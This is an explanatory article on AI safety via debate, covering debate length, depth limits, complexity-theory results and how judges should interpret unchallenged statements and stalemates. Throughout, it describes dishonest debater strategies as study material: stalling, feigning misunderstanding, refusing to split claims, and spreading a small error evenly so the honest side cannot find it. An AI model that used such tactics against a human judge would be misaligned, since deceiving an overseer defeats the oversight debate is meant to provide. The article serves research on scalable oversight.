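# Debate of known, fixed length: what debaters and judges can infer from the rounds that remain

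## How AI debate works and what its length means

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot reliably answer. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people who train them.

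The debaters and the judge often know in advance when a debate will end, and this affects what the judge can reasonably conclude. If Bob doesn't attack one of Alice's statements while he still has five chances to do so, his silence seems to give the judge some reason to trust the statement, but it seems to give very little if he is silent because no time remains. The intuition is that the more chances there were to attack a statement that survived, the more the judge should trust it. Testing this intuition requires specifying exactly what runs out and who knows when it will.

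### The game and the judge

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

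The debaters learn by self-play, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. Copies of one model take both sides, the verdict serves as the reward, and over many games the model shifts towards whatever wins. After training, users can skip the argument, because the system can give its answer at step 2 and stop. The length of a debate therefore matters mainly during training, where it limits how much scrutiny an answer can face as the model learns which answers win.

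A judge who only graded answers would reward the ones that look good. In *Writeup*, their report on work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how convincing the answers seem to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. Debate gives the judge an easier job. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. A full explanation of why the move was good would cover an enormous tree of possible continuations, while one game between strong players follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues hope that a debate gives the same kind of evidence about an argument. This depends on what they call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it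 holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

An example in "AI safety via debate" shows why the stopping point matters. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge returns to Bali. Neither debater has lied, but stopping after the third statement would have left the judge with the wrong answer.

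### A judge who can add only two numbers

For example, suppose the judge can add two numbers but no more. The question is what 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6 add up to. The correct answer is 64, but Alice claims 65.

The judge cannot test that claim directly, so the rules require Alice to support it by splitting the list in half and stating the sum of each half. She gives 33 for the first four numbers and 32 for the last four. The judge can confirm that 33 and 32 make 65. Her two sums must add up to 65 to pass this check, but the true sums add up to 64, so at least one of hers must be wrong.

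Bob can add the whole list and knows that the last four numbers add up to 31, so he challenges Alice's claim of 32. Alice again splits the numbers, claiming that 14 and 3 make 17 and that 8 and 6 make 15. Bob challenges the 15. The judge adds 8 and 6 and gets 14, so Alice loses.

This debate needs two splits. If it had ended after the first, the judge would have had Alice's 32 and Bob's 31 as totals for a group of four numbers, and no way to tell which was right. Each further split halves the disputed group, so doubling the length of the list adds only one split. A list of 1,024 numbers needs nine splits to reduce the dispute to a pair. The judge performs ten additions in all, nine to check that Alice's parts match her totals and one at the end. Adding up the whole list would take 1,023.

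Bob has to challenge the false half. If he had challenged the 33, Alice would have split it into 19 and 14, both true, and either would have passed the judge's check. The verdict follows the last disputed claim, so Bob would have lost even though Alice had lied from the start. The example is also easier for Bob than most real questions, because a false total always contains a false half and Bob always knows which half it is.

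### Rounds, depth and reading time

"Length" can refer to three different quantities, and a limit on one of them need not limit the others.

A round is one exchange in which each debater may make a statement. Irving and colleagues mostly count single statements, so six of their statements make three rounds. Depth is the number of times a debate may zoom in on a disputed part of an earlier claim. In the list example, each round adds one level of depth, because it consists of one split by Alice and one choice by Bob. But when Barnes and colleagues let people debate in free text, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to stall. Often each side kept restating its most attractive point, so further rounds added no depth.

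Their remedy was a set of rules that forces the debate deeper into the argument. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then up to 250 characters of objections to the other side's argument. The debater whose argument is under attack either concedes each objection, which makes it part of the argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit falls by one. When the limit reaches zero, or if no objection is challenged, the judge decides the current dispute, and whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate.

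A debate's remaining depth, written N, is the number of times it can still zoom in. A debate that starts with a depth limit of two has at most three rounds, at N = 2, N = 1 and N = 0. At N = 0, the debaters can still make claims and object to them, but nobody can open another round to find out who is right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses depth in the same way in a more recent protocol. Alice breaks a claim into q sub-claims. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them or picks one sub-claim to pursue. After d levels, a human judges the claim that is left. Exploring every branch would mean examining on the order of q^d claims, while the debate visits one per level. With nine splits into two halves, there would be 512 pairs of numbers, and the judge adds only one of those pairs.

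The last quantity is how much the judge has to take in. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide, which is a tighter constraint than any count of rounds. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide the debate correctly, just as an amateur can referee a Go game by checking each move against the rules and then looking at the score. But they suspect that real people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

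*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) separates how much the debaters write from how much the judge reads. It examines how few bits of the transcript the judge has to read when a debate runs for k rounds. Its main device is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single wrong step. For the list, Alice would write down every partial sum at once (19, 14, 17 and 15, then 33 and 32, then 65), so the debate would not need to zoom in. Bob would point to the line where 8 and 6 make 15, and the judge would do one addition.

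The count of two splits for eight numbers depends on Alice stating only two partial sums at a time. Shorter statements require more depth. If statements can be as long as the whole computation, the debate needs very little depth, but Alice has to write everything out and Bob has to search all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on how many bits the judge needs to read, which is about 23 for a logical circuit of a million gates. They also show that any problem that polynomially long debates can decide has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

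### Four ways to end a debate

A debate has a known length when the debaters and the judge learn the limit before the first statement. In a typical example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers told each AI debater that the debate would last three rounds and set a word limit. They also asked the debaters not to write closing summaries, since more rounds would follow, and forbade them to concede. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters revealed pixels of an image one at a time, and the game ended after a fixed number of turns.

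With a hidden limit, the organisers also fix the number of rounds but don't tell the debaters. They may or may not tell the judge. A judge who knows how many rounds were left can use that to interpret a debater's silence, even though the debaters could not have planned around the limit. The limit has to vary during a long training run, because systems that play thousands of games with the same limit will learn it even if the instructions leave it out.

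Under random stopping, the debate ends after each round with some fixed probability. If that probability is one in five, debates last five rounds on average. A debate that continues past its tenth round still has five more to come on average, as it did at the start, so nobody can tell from the round number that the end is near.

Finally, a participant can choose when to stop. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, the debate continues until one debater resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. They explicitly reject letting the judge stop on feeling confident, because the judge could have felt confident about Bali before hearing about the passport. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) does give the judge that power. Its instructions for the AI debaters include the line "Eventually, the Judge decides to end the debate", and require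 each debater to defend its claim until then.

Real designs often combine these endings. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the rules contain the same sentence about the judge ending the debate but also set a maximum of five rounds. The OpenAI rules of 2019 set a known depth limit but end the debate early whenever no objection stands challenged, so the judge can see whether a debate ended before the limit. Which ending works best depends on how debaters behave as the end approaches, and the choice also affects how much the judge can infer from a silence.

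### What a longer debate can decide in theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives one precise sense in which longer debates settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

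With no debate, the judge H can answer only the questions that a fast program can answer, a class called P. If Alice may make one statement, she can give H evidence to check, such as a completed sudoku. H can then answer the questions in NP, whose "yes" answers a fast program can verify given the right evidence. If Bob may reply, Alice wins on question q when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every").

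The debate about eight numbers has this form. Suppose the question is whether the sum is 65. The answer is yes if there is a split Alice can offer such that, for either half Bob attacks, there is a further split such that, for either pair he attacks, every addition is correct. This formula has four quantifiers, one for each of the four statements made over two rounds. It is false for 65 because Bob can answer every split Alice could offer, but true for 64 because Alice has a split he can't answer.

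Irving and colleagues set out the whole progression, and pair each step with the kind of machine learning that resembles it:

| Statements | Condition for "yes" | Class | What the judge can settle | Similar form of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Questions a fast program answers alone | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Questions with quickly checkable evidence | Reinforcement learning |
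| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, level 2 | Questions where the evidence must survive any reply | Games of two moves |
| n, a fixed number | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP, level n | Questions that turn on n alternating moves | Games of n moves |
| Polynomially many | As many quantifiers as the question's length calls for | PSPACE | Questions solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take | Games of variable length |

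The levels from P upwards form the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra statement moves the debate up one level. Complexity theorists generally believe that every level contains problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it. So even in this idealised setting, the extra power of one more statement is partly a conjecture.

A debate with a fixed number of statements, however large, stays at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. To get past every level, the limit on statements has to grow with the size of the question. If it grows polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. This class includes perfect play in a turn-limited version of Go. The short proof starts from a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with polynomially many alternating quantifiers,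 then uses the quickly checkable part of the formula as the judge. Li and colleagues trace the idea of unlimited provers persuading a fast verifier to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

Counting primes shows how debate can help a judge settle a question that would take too long to check directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. A fast program can test whether any single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. Bob says which half she has wrong, Alice divides that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests.

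There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob attacks the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob attacks the claim of two. She splits it into one prime among 12 and 13, which is correct, and one among 14 and 15, which is wrong. Bob attacks the wrong claim, so Alice has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. She picks 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 times 5.

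Sixteen numbers took four splits. Thirty splits would cover more than a billion, and the judge only has to check one addition at each split. The same halving works for a long deterministic simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until the dispute is about a single step.

Some questions need much deeper debates than others. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of any number, because Alice names one and loses if Bob can name a better one. The average of a large data set has no such shortcut. Irving and colleagues note that the natural debate about it has to keep dividing the data, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the data set's size, as it did for the list. A limit of three rounds could therefore be more than enough for one question and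 far too few for another of the same length.

All of this theory concerns debates of known length. The number of quantifiers is fixed before anyone moves, so the debater with the last one knows that no reply can follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the length in their model is fixed and known to the parties. The PSPACE result does not carry over directly to a debate that might stop at any moment or to one that the judge can cut short.

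It also assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. To play the prime-counting game perfectly, Bob has to know the exact number of primes in every range Alice mentions, and Alice needs the same knowledge to defend a true count. Irving and colleagues offer their complexity results only as analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains that even if a protocol is correct for unlimited debaters, an honest debater may be able to win only by searching through every possible solution. Debaters with limited computing power may fail to find a flaw however many rounds they have left.

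## What a judge can infer from an unchallenged statement

In the debate about eight numbers, the judge caught Alice's mistake without seeing anyone add up the first four. To conclude that the true total is 64, the judge has to accept her sum of 33 for those four because Bob did not challenge it.

When an argument is too long for the judge to read, any debate about it depends on what the judge can infer from unchallenged statements. Irving and colleagues leave open how the judge should make these inferences. Their sample instruction, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", doesn't help with claims that the judge can't check.

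### Judging by honest opinion

In July 2020, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in an online discussion that the obvious ways of judging a debate all fail. The simplest way is to read the debate and vote for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Demski tested this on the same kind of problem, with a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two of them.

Early in training, both debaters argue badly, and either could be wrong about anything. A judge who distrusts them can't conclude that Bob's total is right just because Alice gave a false sum. The judge sees unverified claims about parts of the list, plus one or two additions. Alice gains nothing by splitting the list in half, because the judge has no more reason to believe her totals for the halves than her total for the whole list. Training therefore doesn't reward splitting, which the whole method depends on.

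More trust doesn't solve the problem. Demski considered a version in which Alice answers first and Bob has to pick a different answer. Once training has gone well, the judge knows that Alice's answer is usually better, so the judge believes her from the start and discounts Bob's objections as what a debater with the wrong answer would say. In Demski's parody of such a debate, the first AI claims that a sum is 92 and refuses to give supporting claims, which the second AI could attack. The second claims that the sum is 91 and gives subtotals of 50 and 41 for its two halves. The first replies only that its opponent is lying, and wins because first speakers are usually honest.

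Judges of high-school debates often use a different convention. They treat an unanswered claim as established and a refuted claim as lost, unless someone refutes the refutation. Demski rejected this too, because it rewards whoever speaks last. Nobody can answer the final statement, so it stands even if it is false. He also considered a rule that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. But this judge can't recognise a false total for four numbers without help, so a debater's safest course is again to state a total and refuse to break it up.

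Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Demski, defended the honest judge. Kosoy proposed assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other, so that the judge has no reason to favour whoever spoke first, and starting the training with human debates, so that the debaters don't begin from nothing. Demski agreed that assigned sides would greatly reduce his problem. But Kosoy was thinking of arguments that the debaters can explain to the judge in full, so the judge doesn't have to interpret a debater's silence. For a list of a million numbers, the judge still needs a rule for unchallenged statements.

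### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, answered Demski with a rule that depends on how much depth is left:

- If no depth is left, the judge makes a best guess after looking at what the debaters said.
- If N+1 levels are left and neither debater challenges any of the other's statements, the judge gives the best answer on the assumption that each debater could have defended every one of their statements in a debate of depth N.

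Challenging a statement would use up one level, so the number of levels left would fall from N+1 to N. A statement is defensible at depth N if its author would probably win a debate about it with N levels left.

Under this rule, unlike the high-school convention, the judge gives a last-minute statement almost no credit. Suppose Alice argues that X follows from Y and Z, and no rounds remain. Christiano's judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident, and should otherwise prefer a hedged answer to a confident one.

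The judge can work out what to infer at greater depths by starting from depth 0, where the judge can settle a dispute about the sum of two numbers by adding them. Suppose one level is left, and Alice claims that 7, 12, 5 and 9 add up to 33 because the first pair adds up to 19 and the second to 14. If Bob challenges neither sum, the judge assumes that Alice could have defended each one at depth 0. A false sum would have failed there, so both sums are correct, and so is the total.

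One level further up, Alice states totals for two groups of four numbers, and with two levels left, Bob challenges neither. The judge assumes that she could have defended each total at depth 1. She couldn't have defended a false total for four numbers at that depth against a good opponent, so these totals are also right. Each extra level doubles the size of the group for which Bob's silence shows that the total is right, and at depth N that group has 2^(N+1) numbers.

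The judge can infer much less from the same silence when the claim is larger. If Alice had stated a total for sixteen numbers with two levels left, a challenge would have started a debate of depth 1. That debate would have ended in a dispute about eight numbers, where the judge could only guess.

Nobody has a formula like this for questions outside arithmetic. Christiano called the strength of the inference an open research question and hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as N grows. He also said that the rule's assumption would be false early in training, when Bob might overlook a blatant error. Even at the end of training, it would hold only in a weaker form, in which neither debater expects to win a debate of depth N by a significant margin.

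The weaker version matters when a conclusion depends on many unchallenged statements. A debate about 1,024 numbers leaves nine halves unchallenged, and the judge can work out the total only if all nine are right. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all nine would be right only 63% of the time. The verdict depends only on the last dispute, so a judge can pick the right winner without good grounds to believe the winner's whole answer.

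Christiano's rule gives debaters a reason to support their claims. If Alice justifies her answer and Bob neither justifies his own nor challenges hers, Alice wins. At first she may get away with false justifications, but once Bob learns to challenge them, she has to use ones she can defend.

Demski remained sceptical about part of this in a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He points out that the argument for debate reaching PSPACE needs a judge who accepts claims about large computations until someone disproves them, which he finds strange behaviour for a human. If the judge instead evaluates each claim on its merits, Demski's argument supports only NP, the class of questions with quickly checkable evidence. Much of the theoretical gain from longer debates therefore depends on trusting statements that nobody challenged.

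### What has to be true of the opponent

Irving and colleagues rely on a simple version of this inference in a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can see the photograph but the judge can't, and each debater may reveal one pixel per game. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal it and win. By not revealing it, he effectively admits that she is telling the truth.

This works because Bob can see the pixel, one pixel settles the dispute, revealing it wins him the game, and he knows he can still reveal it. In a debate, the judge must similarly assume that Bob would see a flaw in Alice's statement, could expose it within N levels, would gain by exposing it, and knows N.

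Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without seeing where her argument fails. This happened to Barnes and colleagues when one researcher played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts farther, and she couldn't find the mistake. An opponent in her position might challenge nothing, or challenge a true step.

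In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano suggested that judges may be able to trust an argument only when debaters could find its flaws by searching at random. Such an argument would have to be short enough to search, or so robust that it is wrong only if it contains many errors.

Bob may also see the flaw but need more than N levels to show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. The judge doesn't know the mathematics, so the debate has to continue until the debaters disagree about an inference simple enough for the judge to check. If that takes ten levels and three remain, a debater who knows the lemma is false might still let it pass.

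Whether Bob gains by challenging a statement depends on the rules and on what else he could attack. Competitive debaters lose marks for arguments they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues want their judge to let a debater win by exposing a single flaw, which keeps debates short but makes some silences uninformative. Suppose Alice splits her 65 into 35 and 30, when the true halves are 33 and 31. Bob could win by attacking the 35, so his silence about the 30 would be no evidence that it is right.

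Christiano's rule avoids this problem because it covers only the case where nobody challenges anything. So it doesn't justify trusting Alice's 33 in the original debate, where Bob challenged the other half. The judge has better grounds for trusting it if Bob has also stated his own totals, 64 overall and 31 for the last four numbers, because he is then committed to 33 for the rest.

Under some rules, a debater can also lose points by making a challenge. In Demski's scoring system in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater gains one point for a convincing refutation and loses two if the opponent then refutes it. A challenge is therefore worthwhile only if it is at least twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. Under the later rules that Barnes and Christiano describe, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to open another round, and the debate ends if neither will do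 so. A judge can then infer from silence that neither debater thought a challenge was worth the lost points.

Finally, Bob has to know how many levels are left. If he thinks one remains when there are three, he won't begin a challenge that needs two. A judge who knows the true number will then give his silence too much weight. Christiano's debaters know the length, and Demski thought this knowledge would encourage indefensible statements near the end.

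### How much a silence is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the evidence could grow with depth. Suppose that true statements always survive, and that a false one escapes exposure in a debate of depth N with probability (1/2)^N. Bayes' rule tells the judge how to update the odds that the statement is true:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

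The first probability is 1 and the second is (1/2)^N, so silence multiplies the odds by 2^N, where N is the depth of the debate that a challenge would have opened. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that a fifth of false statements have flaws that no debater can find, however much depth is left.

| N | Odds multiplied by | A 50% belief becomes | A 10% belief becomes | Multiplier if a fifth of false statements have unfindable flaws |
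|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 18% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 31% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 47% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99% | 5.0 |

At N = 0, true and false statements survive equally often, so silence leaves the judge's belief unchanged. At N = 3, silence multiplies the odds that a statement is true by eight, but one that began with a 10% chance of being true is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

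If some flaws can't be found, the multiplier can never exceed 5, because at least a fifth of false statements survive at any depth. Going from three levels to ten then makes the evidence only 1.5 times stronger, compared with 128 times if every flaw can be found. A judge who doesn't know how common unfindable flaws are can't tell how much the seven extra levels strengthened the evidence.

The evidence also doesn't have to grow smoothly with N. If perfect debaters leave a total for eight numbers unchallenged, the judge learns almost nothing about whether it is correct when N is 0 or 1, but can be certain it is correct when N is 2. A judge using the halving rule here would trust the total too much at N = 1 and too little at N = 2.

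### The OpenAI rules of early 2020

When Demski asked for the complete judging procedure, Christiano referred him to the rules Barnes and colleagues had published earlier that year for conceding and challenging objections.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate these rules with a debater who claims there are nine primes up to 20 and an opponent who objects that there are eight. The next round is about whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and the one after that is about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Since 7 is the only prime in that range, the judge accepts the objection, and the debater who made it wins.

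If several challenged objections could start the next round, the dishonest debater chooses which one does. Barnes and colleagues chose this rule to make their test harder for the honest side.

They call the judge's final decision arbitration, and the judge's instructions depend on whether any depth remains. If it does, the debaters could have continued but chose not to. The organisers tell the judge to assume two things:

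1. If the debaters had argued about any conceded objection, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it as valid.
2. There are no obvious objections to any other claim that the judge would probably have accepted.

When the depth limit is zero, the judge can make neither assumption. The debaters had no opportunity to challenge an objection, so the lack of a challenge is not evidence that the objection is valid. The judge has to decide from the arguments themselves, using earlier rounds mainly to understand what the final claims mean.

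The two assumptions are a softer version of Christiano's rule, since they refer to "obvious" objections and to what would "probably" have happened. A judge is instructed to make the same assumptions about an unchallenged statement whether one level of debate remains or five.

In both cases, the judge also hears that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. So if the debaters agree about something, the judge can take it as true. Barnes and colleagues know that the assumption of one honest debater may be false, since both might lie. They argue that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption. But they worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a model no incentive to become slightly less dishonest, which resembles Demski's complaint about early training.

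Christiano told Demski that under OpenAI's newer rules, the final dispute no longer decided the whole debate. After settling it, the debaters would return to the original question and could make new arguments or concede. A debater who had made an untenable claim would eventually be penalized.

### Why the judge's update is circular

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" their instructions did not correctly describe how a judge should update. The meaning of a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it.

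In their example, a dishonest debater currently has a 10% chance of winning, and so has an incentive to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if she is more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding.

Suppose Bob is the dishonest debater and raises an objection that would succeed 15% of the time. Alice has an 85% chance of winning if she challenges it and, because the objection is minor, an 88% chance if she concedes, so she concedes. Under the instructions, the judge should then infer that the objection would probably have succeeded, although its chance was only 15%.

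More generally, let w be Alice's chance of winning after she concedes. She concedes any objection whose chance of success is greater than 1 − w. When w is 88%, the judge can infer from a concession only that the objection had a more than 12% chance of success. The judge's instruction is reliable only if w is 50% or less, which means that conceding seriously damages her case.

But how much a concession hurts Alice's case depends on how the judge reacts. If the judge treats concessions as serious admissions, Alice will fight all but the strongest objections, and the few she concedes will deserve that weight. If the judge mostly ignores concessions, she can concede points with little harm to her case, so her concessions will mean little. In either case, the debaters' behaviour can confirm the judge's interpretation.

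The same reasoning applies when Bob raises no objection. He stays silent if no objection would improve his chance of winning. When that chance is 10%, his silence shows that he sees no objection with a better than 10% chance of success, which is good evidence for Alice's claim. When it is 80%, his silence shows only that he sees none with a better than 80% chance. The judge should therefore give more weight to silence from a debater who is losing, even with the same depth left.

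Christiano didn't think imprecise instructions were holding debate back. The organisers told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. He expected the better debater to win by choosing arguments simple enough to support conclusively within the available depth. Exactly how a judge interprets a debater's silence then matters less, provided the question has such an argument and the debater can find it.

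## What a judge can infer from conflicting answers left unresolved

Sometimes a debate ends before anyone can settle who is right about a disputed statement. In a reply to Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano said that when the debaters agree they can't resolve two conflicting answers in the time left, the strength of the judge's inference depends on how much time that is. He added that if no time is left, the judge can infer nothing from the conflict.

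Stopping the debate about eight numbers after one split shows why. The judge is left with Alice's 32 and Bob's 31 for the last four numbers, and any false total would have survived as easily as the true one. If good debaters with one level left agree that they can't settle a dispute about a sum, it must be about more than four numbers, because they could have settled a dispute about four. With N levels left, it must be about more than 2^(N+1) numbers.

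Even with no time left, the judge can still rely on anything they can check directly, such as that Alice's two subtotals add up to 65. Only the debaters' failure to settle the dispute stops being evidence.

It is less clear what the judge learns when time does remain. Christiano left open what to conclude when two answers, A and B, are both defensible at depth N. He thought this question was very similar to asking when iterated amplification gives good answers. In that related training method, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants.

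### The odds between the two answers

Bayes' rule implies that a judge won't necessarily learn more about which answer is right if both answers survive with more time left.

Suppose exactly one of the two answers is true. At depth N, a true answer survives with probability t and a false one with probability f, independently of each other. If Alice is right, both answers survive with probability t × f. If Bob is right, they both survive with probability f × t. So:

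odds after = odds before × (t × f) / (f × t) = odds before

If both answers survive, a judge who was 70% confident in Alice's answer should still be 70% confident, whether N is one or a hundred. A larger N makes f smaller, so both answers survive less often, but the chance that they do is the same whoever is right.

The odds do move if one answer would have been easier to expose than the other if it were false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives an example. In its model, called feature debate, each debater reveals one true fact per round. If the question is whether all of K facts hold, a debater who correctly says "yes" has to reveal all K to prove it, while her opponent only has to avoid revealing them.

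For example, suppose the question is whether twenty documents are all genuine. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and they have five rounds. If one document is a forgery, Bob can show it to the judge, so Alice's false "yes" goes unrefuted only if he overlooks it. Suppose that happens 10% of the time. If all twenty are genuine, Alice can't show them all in five rounds, so Bob's false "no" always goes unrefuted. Both answers therefore go unrefuted ten times as often when Alice is right, and a judge who began at 50% should now be 91% confident in her. If Bob had never had a chance to show a forgery, the judge should have stayed at 50%. In this case, Christiano's claim about time does apply to which of the two answers is right.

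Kovařík and Carey's judge would miss this inference because it treats the facts it sees as if nobody had selected them. If each document had an even chance of being genuine, this judge would initially put the chance that all twenty were genuine at about one in a million. After Alice had shown five genuine ones, it would raise that chance to just one in 32,768 and would side with Bob.

### Third answers

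The calculation above assumes that one of the two answers is right, which judges often can't know. Demski pointed out that if the organisers push the debaters' answers apart without favouring either, both answers are probably wrong, because both have had to move away from the best one.

The debaters can't easily change their answers once they have started. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" They think Bob should win, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge may therefore have to consider a third answer that neither debater will defend.

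Suppose the judge gives Alice's answer a 40% chance of being right, Bob's 40%, and some third answer 20%. Suppose also that a true answer always survives the debate, while a false one survives a debate of depth N with probability (1/2)^N. If the third answer is right, Alice's and Bob's answers are both false, and both have to survive. The middle column of the table shows how the chance that the third answer is right falls if both survive.

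| N | Chance of a third answer if the two flaws are separate | Chance of a third answer if both share a flaw that neither exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 67% |

The last column covers the case where both answers depend on the same mistake. For example, Alaska and Bali might both depend on the assumption that the traveller can get time off work. If neither debater can attack that assumption without also defeating their own answer, both answers always survive when the third answer is right. A longer stalemate then makes the third answer more likely.

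At N = 0, the judge learns nothing in either case, as Christiano said. With more time, the judge learns something, but can't tell which way to update without knowing whether the debaters could share a flaw. Shared flaws could be common. Demski passed on a remark by Misha Yagudin that many apparently yes-or-no questions turn out to have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong".

### How deep the flaw lies

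A judge can also infer from a stalemate how much depth it would take to settle the dispute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge considers five possibilities equally likely: exposing the flaw takes one, two, three or four levels, or no depth is enough because neither debater can find it.

If two strong debaters with three levels left agree that they can't settle a dispute, only the last two possibilities remain, at 50% each, so a second debate with four levels would have a 50% chance of settling it. If they had only one level left, four possibilities would remain, and a second debate with four levels would have a 75% chance. If they had no levels left, the judge couldn't rule out any of the five.

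When a debate reaches a stalemate with more time left, the judge can infer more about the depth of the flaw, but extra depth is also less likely to help. In this example, the chance that nobody can find the flaw rises from 20% to 50% when the debaters give up with three levels left.

### How far off a numerical answer can be

When the answers are numbers, the judge can use the gap between them to infer a minimum for the larger error. If Alice estimates a risk at 30% and Bob at 70%, at least one of them is wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

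To put an upper limit on the error, the judge needs to know how much the missing information could matter. Kovařík and Carey prove such a limit for a version of their model in which each statement reveals one binary digit of one fact. They assume that the first fact accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. Let L be the most the answer could vary. Their proof shows that after 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, optimal debaters will give answers no further from the truth than:

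L × (n + 2) / 2^(n+1)

On a 100-point scale, this gives a maximum error of about 31 points after six rounds, 19 after ten and 11 after fifteen. These are rounds already used, while Christiano's N counts levels still available. Kovařík and Carey then simplify the limit to L/2^⌊√N⌋ for a debate of N rounds, but they make an algebra mistake, and the simpler formula doesn't follow from their proof for short debates.

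They also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing how much each fact matters. The organisers can have the debaters speak in the opposite order and see how much their scores change. If the change is large, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Small errors can survive even in debates with many levels. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which the debaters can count exactly only within small intervals and must estimate the count for larger ones. A dishonest debater claims a total that is slightly too high and divides the excess evenly between the two halves at every split. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, so she picks one at random, and the excess in the disputed part halves each time.

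With twenty splits, the range contains about a million small intervals. If the false total is 1,000 too high, the chance that the last interval contains an error is about one in a thousand. If it is several million too high, almost every interval contains one. In this setting, a total that survives is unlikely to be very far off, but the judge has little reason to think it is exactly right.

### Choosing arguments that fit the available depth

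Christiano expected good debaters to avoid most of these stalemates by choosing arguments that fit the available depth. The judge would ignore a statement if the debaters could justify conflicting positions on it at that depth.

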